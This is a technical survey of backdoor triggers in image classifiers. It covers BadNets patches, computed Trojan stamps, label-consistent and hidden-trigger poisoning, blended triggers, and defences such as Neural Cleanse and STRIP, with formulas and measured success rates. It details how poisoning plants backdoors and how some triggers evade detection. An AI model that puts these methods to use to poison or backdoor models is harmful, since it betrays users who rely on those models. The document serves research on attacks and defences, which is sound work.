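# Trigger design for backdoors in image classifiers

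## What a backdoor trigger is and how it is judged

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, an animal or a type of road sign. A backdoored classifier works normally unless a picture contains a particular visual feature, called the trigger, in which case it returns a label that an attacker chose in advance. The trigger can be a coloured square in one corner, a faint pattern over the whole frame or a pair of glasses on a face. The standard example is a road-sign network in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It classified ordinary signs about as accurately as a network without a backdoor, but classified a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

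Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for a clean image whose correct label is $y$, $T$ for the trigger function that turns a clean image into a triggered one, and $t$ for the target class, the label the attacker wants. The attacker's goal, much as Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *COMBAT*, write it, is a model for which

$$f(x) = y \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(T(x)) = t$$

for every image $x$. Real models satisfy both equations only most of the time, so experiments report how often each one holds.

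A backdoor is a property of the model, distinct from the trigger in the image that activates it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the backdoor as a region in the network's internal feature space where every point leads to the target class. The attacker's trigger moves an image into that region, but other changes to the image can do the same.

### Training on poisoned images

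Most attackers plant the backdoor through the training data. The attacker picks a share of the training images (the poisoning rate), applies $T$ to each of them and, in the simplest version, changes their labels to $t$. These poisoned images go into the training set alongside the clean ones. Training then proceeds as usual: the procedure adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the total loss $L$, a measure of the gap between predictions and labels, as small as possible. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split that total into a clean part and a poisoned part:

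$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, t\big)$$

Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two sums, so it can lower the first with weights that recognise objects and the second with weights that detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues described the ideal result as two parallel networks, one that performs the normal task and another that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output. Their attacker could not change the architecture, so one network had to do both jobs. In such a network trained on handwritten digits, they found first-layer filters that seemed only to detect the trigger.

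A network can learn the trigger from few examples because every image with the trigger in the poisoned data has the label $t$, which makes the trigger a more reliable clue than fur or wheels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats triggers as planted spurious correlations, features that predict the label in the training set but have nothing to do with it in the world. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured how strong such a clue is. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, put a red square on a random 1% of the training images and relabelled those images. Then they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Models trained on more poisoned images more strongly favoured the attacker's label for triggered images, while their output on clean images did not change.

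How easily a network learns a trigger may matter as much as the trigger's reliability. Networks tend to fit the simplest predictive features first (simplicity bias), and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) builds a defence on the assumption that triggers are among those features. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, partly supports this assumption. In most of the settings tracked on CIFAR-10, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned images all pulling the weights toward a single class. The small BadNets patch was an exception, as the network eventually learned it well but took longer than it did with the clean images. Wu and colleagues suspect that the random changes applied to images during training often damaged the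 patch because it was so small.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a fraction $\pi$ of one class. It solves a simplified case exactly, with two classes of normally distributed data and a single artificial neuron. If the model works with fixed features, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger ten times stronger. If the model can learn a feature of its own, the strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, and the same attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times stronger. In both cases the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$, which is negligible when $\pi$ is small. The exact result covers one neuron, but in experiments with full networks on CIFAR-10 and two other image sets, networks that learned their features also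 needed a weaker trigger than those with fixed features at every poisoning rate tested.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker searches for an alteration that exploits weaknesses in an honestly trained model. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples bugs in non-malicious models. A backdoor attacker changes the model before anyone uses it and can therefore choose the trigger freely, including one that would have no effect on an honest model.

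A backdoor trigger and an adversarial pattern can look alike, since a single adversarial pattern sometimes fools a model on many different images. Testing the trigger on a model trained without poisoned data can tell them apart, because a real backdoor trigger should rarely work on that model. Huynh and colleagues ran this test on their own attack, in which a neural network generates the trigger. In their first version, the model assigned triggered images to the target class 94.72% of the time after 5% poisoning and 91.29% of the time after none, so the generator had produced adversarial noise and the poisoning contributed almost nothing. After they added a penalty for triggers that fool a clean model, the rates were 97.73% with poisoning and 6.60% without it.

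Some natural features also control the output of clean models. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet data (a very large photograph collection) label it "tennis ball", and they argue that most definitions would count the ball as a backdoor trigger. Seddik and Seddik do not count a trigger as a backdoor if the clean model already follows it. This narrower definition is better for comparing trigger designs because it counts only what the attacker taught the model. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) also supports this distinction, reporting that patterns recovered from clean models worked on backdoored ones, while patterns recovered from backdoored models did not work on clean ones.

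### Attackers, labels and targets

What an attacker can build depends on their access. A data-only attacker can alter training images, for instance by publishing a poisoned dataset, but does not control the training. A training-control attacker also runs the training. Gu and colleagues considered the second kind, in a scenario where a customer sends a network design to an outside company, gets back trained weights and accepts them if accuracy on a private set of test images reaches an agreed level. The company can change the loss function or the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. It can also, as Wu and colleagues note, optimise the trigger and the weights together, which is how several of the least visible attacks work. For this reason, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues warn against ranking attacks with different access on one scale in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a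 comparison of ten attacks.

An attacker also chooses whether to change the labels of the poisoned images. Dirty-label poisoning changes the label of each altered image to the target class, so someone checking the data may find a dog labelled "cat". Clean-label poisoning alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct. This is much harder to make work, because the network can classify those images by their content without relying on the trigger. Huynh and colleagues found that the BadNets patch with clean labels, at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, succeeded on 5.49% of triggered images. Tajalli and colleagues measured 100% with dirty labels at the same rate.

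Poisoning rates for the two kinds of attack also need careful interpretation. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a clean-label attack that poisons 5% of the whole training set alters half of the target class. Guo and colleagues define a separate per-class rate to show this.

Finally, the attacker chooses which class the network should assign to triggered images. In an all-to-one attack, the usual arrangement unless otherwise stated, every triggered image is assigned to the same class. In an all-to-all attack, the assigned class depends on the true class. Gu and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits to label a triggered image of the digit $i$ as $i+1$. The network had to recognise both the trigger and the digit, but it still missed the attacker's label on only 0.56% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without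 the backdoor.

### Counting successes on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, spread evenly over ten classes. A 5% poisoning rate alters 2,500 training images, and a 0.3% rate alters 150. Tajalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, at both rates. The table shows their results for a BadNets patch and a trigger that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image.

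| Training data | Poisoned images | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 94.7% | – |
| Patch, 5% | 2,500 | 94.5% | 100% |
| Patch, 0.3% | 150 | 94.7% | 100% |
| Blended pattern, 5% | 2,500 | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Blended pattern, 0.3% | 150 | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Benign accuracy is the share of clean test images that the backdoored model labels correctly. For the attack success rate, Guo and colleagues apply the trigger to the test images from every class except the target and count how many the model assigns to the target class:

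$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of triggered images with } y \neq t \text{ that the model labels } t}{\text{number of triggered images with } y \neq t}$$

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate is calculated over 9,000 test images, because the other 1,000 already belong to the target class. A rate of 94.8% is about 8,530 images. Excluding the target class matters most when the rate is low. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that covers the whole test set, under which a model with no backdoor would score around 10% just by labelling the target class correctly. With the target class excluded, a model with no backdoor and 94.7% accuracy would score about 0.6% if its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes.

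An attack's success rate is only meaningful alongside the model's benign accuracy. A model that answers "cat" to every picture has a perfect attack success rate for the target "cat", but its benign accuracy of 10% makes it useless. Milder cases occur in real experiments. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Tajalli and colleagues measured a 99.8% success rate for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, but the model's benign accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 73.3% for a clean model. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect could reject that model without suspecting a backdoor.

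### Measuring the change to the image

Three measures recur in papers that claim a trigger is hard to see. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of the clean image and those of the triggered one:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, either 1 or 255 depending on the scale. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. Each tenfold reduction in the squared error adds 10 decibels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows of the two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the resulting features,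 with 0 meaning no difference.

For CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues report a PSNR of 21.0 for the blended pattern, 25.8 for the BadNets patch and 31.5 for WaNet. The order is the same for SSIM, at 0.784, 0.956 and 0.978. LPIPS is far worse for the blended pattern (0.048) but almost equal for the patch (0.0044) and WaNet (0.0043), although a person can spot the patch easily. All three metrics are imperfect substitutes for human eyesight. The scores also depend on which images a paper measures, since some attackers poison with a weak trigger and use a stronger one later. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, has a PSNR of 24.2 on its training images and 14.9 on the images that set off the backdoor.

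### The image sets

Most experiments use the same few datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, has 43 classes and 39,209 training images. Training on all of ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so researchers use subsets such as Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels) and Imagenette (ten easy classes). Some researchers use face datasets to test triggers that a person could wear. Others use them to classify ordinary attributes. For example, Huynh and colleagues combined three yes-or-no attributes from CelebA, a large face dataset, into eight classes.

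Much of the evidence therefore concerns very small images, and it does not always hold for larger ones. In experiments by Tajalli and colleagues, the blended pattern's success rate at a 0.3% poisoning rate was 94.8% on CIFAR-10 but 73.5% on Imagenette. Wu and colleagues also found that most of the defences they tested did markedly worse on Tiny ImageNet than on three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes.

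### Three demands and the families of trigger

A trigger has to work, stay hidden, and keep working when the image is altered. The attack success rate measures how well it works, provided benign accuracy stays acceptable. The trigger should be hard to notice in the image, and the backdoor should be hard to detect in the model, where internal representations or weights can reveal it. The image may also be cropped, compressed or photographed at an angle before it reaches the classifier. If $A$ is such a change, the attacker needs $f(A(T(x))) = t$, which is a stronger condition than the one in the definition.

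These demands conflict. In *IU* (2026), a paper on nearly invisible triggers, raising the required PSNR made the trigger harder to see but lowered its success rate. Low success can also be mistaken for stealth. Tajalli and colleagues point out that a model's internal representations of triggered and clean images may be similar simply because the model never learned the backdoor.

Researchers group triggers by what $T$ does to the picture. A patch covers a small block of pixels, while a blended or added signal covers the whole image faintly. Warps shift the existing pixels and colour quantization rounds their colours, so neither adds a foreign pattern. Frequency-domain triggers use a transform such as the discrete cosine transform to express the image as a sum of waves, from slow changes to fine detail, and then alter it in that form. $T$ computes a sample-specific trigger afresh from each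 image. A semantic trigger is a meaningful part of the scene, such as a hat, and physical triggers are real objects in front of a camera. The families overlap. Sunglasses can be both semantic and physical, and Wu and colleagues list WaNet as both invisible and sample-specific, the latter because the pixels a warp changes depend on the picture.

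## Visible patches and stamps

A patch trigger replaces a small block of pixels with a fixed pattern, like a sticker on a photograph. Write $p$ for an image that holds the pattern and $m$ for a mask, a grid with one number per pixel that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The trigger function is then

$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x \;+\; m\odot p$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Changing $m$ moves or reshapes the patch, and changing $p$ recolours it. Mask values between 0 and 1 give a semi-transparent stamp. Anyone who looks at the image can usually see a patch, but it is easy to make, works on almost any picture and can be printed on paper.

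### BadNets on digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues first tested two triggers on a small network that classifies MNIST digits. One was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They then added the trigger to copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies the attacker's labels, and retrained the network with them included. In some runs they had to adjust the learning settings to get the training error to settle, which an attacker who controls training can do.

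The single-pixel experiment included a separate attack for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. The network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In the all-to-all attack, that failure rate averaged 0.56%.

These attacks used many poisoned images. Gu and colleagues stress that triggered images could make up as little as 10% of the training set, but their attacker ran the training and had no reason to use fewer. An attacker who can only alter the training data needs far fewer. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) planted a backdoor triggered by a corner patch in CIFAR-10 networks with about 75 relabelled images, or 0.15% of the training set.

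The road-sign experiment used a network that finds signs in street photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 images of US signs. Their three triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They scaled the trigger to the size of each sign but could not match the sign's angle, because the dataset did not include it.

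| Trigger | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The last column shows that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell in all three backdoored networks, and by 12 points in the one with the bomb trigger. Gu and colleagues conclude from the average accuracies that all three would pass a customer's tests, but a customer who checked each class separately would have had reason to question the networks.

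In a second version of the attack, the yellow square made the backdoored network assign each sign to a random wrong class. The network labelled only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. A network without the backdoor correctly labelled 82.0% of triggered signs and 90.0% of clean ones, so the square also lowered accuracy somewhat by covering part of the sign.

BadNets tested the attack physically, using a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate for physical stickers.

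In the digit networks, some first-layer filters seemed to respond only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found no such filters for the stickers in the road-sign network. They suggest that this network has to build up its trigger detector over several layers because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. In the last convolutional layer (the last layer that extracts visual features), they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

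Those neurons can still affect the network after it is retrained for a new task. Gu and colleagues tested a case in which a customer downloads the backdoored US network, keeps its convolutional layers and trains new final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network built from a clean US model. When they multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before handing over the US network, accuracy fell to 68.3% on clean Swedish signs and 45.1% on triggered ones.

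### A patch computed from the network

The BadNets attacker chooses a pattern and trains the network to recognise it. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), the attacker instead computes a pattern that already activates a chosen neuron. This attacker has downloaded a trained network, such as a public face recogniser, but has none of its training data.

The attacker first chooses a shape for the stamp, such as the outline of the Apple logo, and an internal neuron that responds strongly to pixels in that area. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the colours inside the outline to bring the neuron's value as close as possible to a high target. In the paper's illustration, optimising the plain logo raises the neuron's value from 0.1 to 10.

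The attacker next makes substitute training data. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker starts from an average of faces in an unrelated public dataset and changes the pixels until the network identifies the image as that person with high confidence. The image usually looks nothing like the person, but it is good enough for retraining. Finally, the attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output, using each substitute face twice, once with its own label and once with the stamp and the target's label. This strengthens the path from the neuron to the target and weakens other connections to the target, so that unstamped faces are less likely to be misclassified as the target.

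Liu and colleagues also tried simpler designs. An arbitrary logo had a small effect on many neurons, and the retraining needed to amplify those effects damaged the network's normal behaviour. Optimising the stamp to excite the output directly also worked badly, partly because a small stamp may not be able to do this in an unmodified network, and partly because there are no layers after the output to retrain. Averaged over five networks, two of which process speech and text, the full method produced the target output on 96.58% of stamped inputs from the original datasets and increased error on normal inputs by 2.35 percentage points.

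### Keeping the patch from giving away the training data

Poisoned BadNets images have a visible patch and usually a wrong label, either of which can reveal them to someone inspecting the training data. Turner and colleagues tested how easily an inspector could find 100 poisoned images among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to select the 300 training images with the least plausible labels. About 20 of those were poisoned, and their labels were plainly wrong.

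Turner and colleagues found that an obvious remedy, putting the patch only on images that already belong to the target class, hardly works. Even with the patch on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

The label-consistent attack adds a patch to training images but keeps their correct labels. Because the network could classify these images by their content and ignore the patch, the attacker also alters each image just enough to weaken the features that identify it. A person still recognizes a bird in an altered photograph, but the network learns the patch more easily than the bird's features.

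Turner and colleagues weakened the images in two ways. One uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model $G$ that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker finds the list $z_1$ that best reproduces the bird and the list $z_2$ that best reproduces an image from another class, then generates a picture part of the way between them:

$$x' = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\, z_2\big)$$

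With $\tau = 0.2$, every picture they inspected still matched its label. The other way is to turn the training image into an adversarial example. The attacker takes a separate, already trained classifier and looks for the small change that most increases its loss on the correct label:

$$x' = \underset{\|x'-x\|_2 \,\le\, \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)$$

They set $\varepsilon = 300$ for pixel values from 0 to 255. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about 5 levels.

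With 75 adversarially altered images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten target classes. The GAN version was weaker. Turner and colleagues suggest that its blurry images contain few features of any kind, so the network can classify them by learning only a weak link between patch and label. The sharp features of a normal test image easily outweigh that link. An adversarially altered image contains features of a wrong class, so the patch has to outweigh them during training, as it must during the attack. In an experiment that fits this account, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images usually raised the success rate, but adding a lot ruined it.

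During training, the loss on the poisoned images was low with the patch and stayed high when the patch was removed, so the network was classifying these images by the patch. When all 5,000 images of the target class carried the patch, the network relied on it so heavily that it misclassified every clean test image of that class, which exposes the attack.

To make the patch less visible, the attack made the pixels in a 3-by-3 block 16 levels darker or lighter instead of overwriting them with black and white. It also copied the pattern into all four corners, because the random crops and flips of ordinary training had made a patch in one corner almost useless. The combined attack needed at least 300 poisoned images. An attacker can also use a bolder patch at test time than in training. Wherever the faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full black-and-white version succeeded almost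 always.

A faint patch is still in the training data for a careful inspector to find. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, leave it out entirely and show it only at test time. Suppose the attacker wants the network to label patched coffeepots as Scottish deerhounds. Each poisoned image $z$ starts as an ordinary photograph $u$ of a deerhound. The attacker then changes its pixels slightly until its internal features match those of a patched coffeepot $T(s)$:

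$$\min_z \;\big\|\varphi(z) - \varphi(T(s))\big\|_2^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|z-u\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

Here $\varphi$ gives the features at a late layer of the network, and the constraint keeps every colour value within 16 levels (out of 255) of the original. A person sees a correctly labelled deerhound with no patch, but the image's features lie among those of patched coffeepots. Training on it as a deerhound moves the boundary between the classes, so real patched coffeepots end up on the deerhound side. To make the patch work on new photographs and in any position, the attacker samples new coffeepots and patch positions at every optimisation step and pairs each poisoned image with a patched coffeepot that has similar features.

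In the main test, Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network, to tell two ImageNet classes apart. They added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. The network classified 98.2% of clean images correctly but only 43.7% of source images with a patch covering less than 2% of the picture. Ordinary BadNets poisoning with the same number of images lowered accuracy on patched images to 42.4%, so hiding the patch made the attack only slightly less effective. Patch size had a much larger effect. Halving the patch's width raised accuracy on patched images to 63.0%, and doubling it lowered accuracy to 11.8%, although a patch that large can also cover the object.

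The hidden patch was less effective on broader tasks. With 20 classes, it sent 69.3% of patched images from one chosen source class to the target, but only 30.7% when the attacker wanted it to work on every class. It also escaped spectral signatures, a defence that removes training images with statistically unusual features. In eight of ten class pairs, the defence removed none of the 100 poisoned images, even though Saha and colleagues specified which class to search.

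The attack's greatest weakness is that it depends on features the victim may change. The poisoned deerhounds resemble patched coffeepots only in the feature space of the network that the attacker used to make them. When the victim retrained three layers instead of one, accuracy on patched images rose from 50.4% to 64.6%. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack fails against a network trained from scratch. The paper's own hidden-trigger attack works against such networks. It selects which training images to alter, changes them so that they push the network's weights in the direction the attacker wants (gradient matching), and retrains the attacker's copy of the model along the way.

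### Three defences against a small, fixed patch

A customer who receives a finished network may never see the training data. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, looks for the trigger in the network itself. The method assumes that one small pattern sends images from every other class to the target class. If so, pushing all images into the target class should take a much smaller change than pushing them into any other class.

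For each class $c$ in turn, the defence searches for the smallest mask $m$ and pattern $p$ that turn clean images into $c$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\; c\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the pattern works, and the second grows with the area the pattern covers. During the search, the defence adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. It then compares pattern sizes across classes and flags a class as suspicious if its pattern is smaller than the median by more than twice the typical deviation. The typical deviation is the median absolute deviation, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation.

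Wang and colleagues tested four BadNets networks, each with a white square covering about 1% of the image, and two face recognisers that Liu and colleagues had backdoored. All six had a class that deviated by more than three times the typical amount, while no class in the matching clean networks deviated by more than twice that amount. In a network that recognises 1,283 people, the defence flagged the real target but also flagged 23 classes that weren't targets. Searching every class in that network took 5.2 hours, which Wang and colleagues cut to 1.3 hours by dropping unpromising classes early.

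An attacker can evade this search with a large trigger, which does not stand out by its size. Small triggers can also escape if many classes have their own, because the comparison needs most classes to be clean. The search also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that such methods miss triggers that change the style of the whole image.

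In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) check each incoming image instead of searching the network. They assume that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture, including a second picture laid on top of it. They blend the incoming image with many clean ones and measure how much the network's answers vary. In their example, a network labels any digit with a small square in the corner as 7. The answers varied when they blended a clean 8 with other digits, but were always 7 when they blended an 8 carrying the square with the same digits.

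The measure of variation is entropy, averaged over $N$ blended images, where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$ for blend $n$:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

An entropy near 0 means the network is sure of its answer on every blend. The defender measures $H$ on clean images and sets a threshold that would wrongly reject, say, 1% of them. At that setting, Gao and colleagues missed 1.85% of MNIST digits with the square and none of the triggered images in their other four tests. Those tests used a different trigger on MNIST and two patches on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They also detected a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, since the method does not depend on the trigger's size. On traffic signs, ten blends per image were enough, and checking them took about 1.3 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

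A trigger that works only on certain classes is a problem for this defence. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified patched images from seven classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but did so less than 20% of the time for patched ships and trucks. Triggered images still had a different spread of entropies from clean ones, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to use this difference, and Gao and colleagues assume the defender has none.

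The overlay can also make an ordinary patch ineffective. *MISA* (2021), a paper on a rival defence, gives examples of traffic-sign and clothing classifiers where the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap so much that no threshold separates them. There, the blended picture looked unlike anything in the training data, and the network no longer responded to the trigger inside it. *MISA* instead proposes extracting the suspected trigger from the image and inserting it intact into clean images.

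Heatmap defences use the same cut-and-paste idea. Grad-CAM, a standard tool for explaining a classifier's decisions, colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the answer. On a triggered image, the hottest area should be the patch. These defences rely on the trigger being a single compact object that dominates the decision and works just as well when moved to another picture.

Februus, one of the earlier heatmap defences, removes the hottest area from every incoming image and has a generative network repaint the gap. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* that the repainting also damages clean images, and that the right cut-off for "hottest" depends on the size of a patch the defender has never seen. Their method uses the heatmap only for a rough first guess. An evolutionary algorithm,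 which repeatedly varies a set of candidate regions and keeps the best, then looks for the smallest region that accounts for the decision. Every clean image also has a hottest area, such as a dog's face, so the defence treats the region as a trigger only if pasting it onto clean images changes their labels too.

### Is the trigger a defender finds the one the attacker planted?

The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern recovered by searching a backdoored network may not match the planted trigger. In their BadNets networks, the search recovered patterns in the same corner as the planted square and of roughly the same shape, though usually somewhat smaller. In the two face recognisers from Liu and colleagues, the recovered patterns differed from the planted ones in position and appearance. For one of them, the planted square had a mask size of 3,481 and the recovered pattern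 only 311. Both patterns still strongly activated the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor. The average activation of those neurons was 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the recovered pattern and 17.1 with the planted one.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, from March 2026, makes this into a general claim that alternative triggers are an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. The argument starts from how the planted trigger moves an image in feature space. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features just before the last layer, and let $d$ be the average direction in which the trigger shifts them:

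$$d = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\varphi(T(x))] - \mathbb{E}\,[\varphi(x)]}{\big\|\mathbb{E}\,[\varphi(T(x))] - \mathbb{E}\,[\varphi(x)]\big\|_2}$$

The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. In the backdoored networks, a step along $d$ greatly raised the target class's score and barely affected the others. Any pixel change that moves the features along $d$ will therefore raise that class's score, whether or not it looks like the planted patch. Since the network compresses a large number of pixel values into a few hundred features, many pixel changes should produce the same shift.

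This argument is informal and has no theorem, though the paper calls it a proof. It assumes that the trigger shifts most images in a similar direction and that many pixel changes can reproduce that shift. One experiment supports the assumption about direction. Gradually shifting the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along $d$ raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the trigger's full effect, and to nearly 100% at the full effect.

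To find alternative triggers, the paper adjusts each image's pixels, within a fixed limit, to raise both the target's probability and the shift along $d$. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets patch, this succeeded on 99.78% of images, compared with 97.30% for the patch itself. The results on networks that had undergone repair are more important. BAN, which retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, cut the patch's success rate to 11.73%, about chance level. A new search on the repaired network still succeeded on 80.88% of images. After NAD, which retrains the network to imitate a clean one, the patch succeeded on 8.92% of images and a new search on 63.38%. Across four kinds of planted trigger, new searches succeeded 63% to 87% of the time after one of these repairs.

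The proposed explanation is that a repair can break the link between one pattern and the direction $d$ while the last layer still treats $d$ as evidence for the target class. Retraining the network on patched images with correct labels teaches it to ignore that patch, but does not require it to ignore other pixel changes that also shift its features along $d$.

The experiments do not establish that this is what happened, because the alternative triggers are hard to tell apart from ordinary adversarial examples. Each is computed for a single image, unlike a patch that works on every image. A standard adversarial attack that did not use $d$ did just as well, reaching 99.89% on a CIFAR-10 network with the BadNets patch under the same limit on pixel changes. Undefended networks are generally vulnerable to such attacks even without a backdoor. The paper tests the planted triggers on clean networks,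 where they do no better than chance, but reports no success rate for the new searches on clean networks. Huynh and colleagues used that comparison to discover that their first trigger generator was producing adversarial noise.

The new patterns shift the features further along $d$ than standard adversarial examples do, but the search rewards this shift. Moving along $d$ also raises the score for the target class, so any successful attack on that class is likely to move the features partly in that direction.

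*Neural Cleanse* provides stronger evidence, showing that alternative triggers exist, at least for stamps computed from the network's own neurons. Wang and colleagues found a single pattern that worked on almost all images, was far smaller than the patterns for other classes, and had no equivalent in the clean version of the network. This makes detection easier, because a defender can expose a backdoor by finding any pattern that activates it. But it also means that a low success rate for the original patch is not enough to show that a repaired network is clean. The defender would also have to run a new search on the repaired network and on a clean network given the same repair, and find that the target class was no easier to reach in the repaired network.

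## Blended images and added global signals

A trigger spread thinly over the whole picture can escape *Neural Cleanse*, which looks for unusually small patterns, and it leaves no sticker for a person to spot. The simplest way to make one is to blend the picture with a second image $k$, the key pattern, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) did in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*:

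$$T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

Blending uses the patch formula with the same mask value, the blend ratio $\alpha$, at every pixel. Suppose an image pixel $x$ has brightness 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the pattern $k$ has brightness 50 in the same place. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the new value is $0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 200 = 170$. At $\alpha = 0.02$ it is 197, which few people would notice, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 125. The change is $\alpha(k-x)$, so it depends on both the image and the pattern, and a pixel that already matches the pattern does not change.

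### Hello Kitty and random noise

Chen and colleagues attacked a network trained on about 600,000 video frames to recognise 1,283 people. Their attacker could only add images to the training data and knew neither the network nor the rest of the data. The attacker blended a pattern, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into some other face photographs, labelled them as one target person and added them to the training set. An attack using a face with the pattern counted as a success only if the network gave the target person a probability above 85%.

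The table shows success rates with 115 poisoned images. A dash marks a combination without a reported result.

| Pattern | $\alpha$ in training | Test $\alpha = 0.1$ | Test $\alpha = 0.2$ | Test $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 24.2% | 75.4% | – |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |

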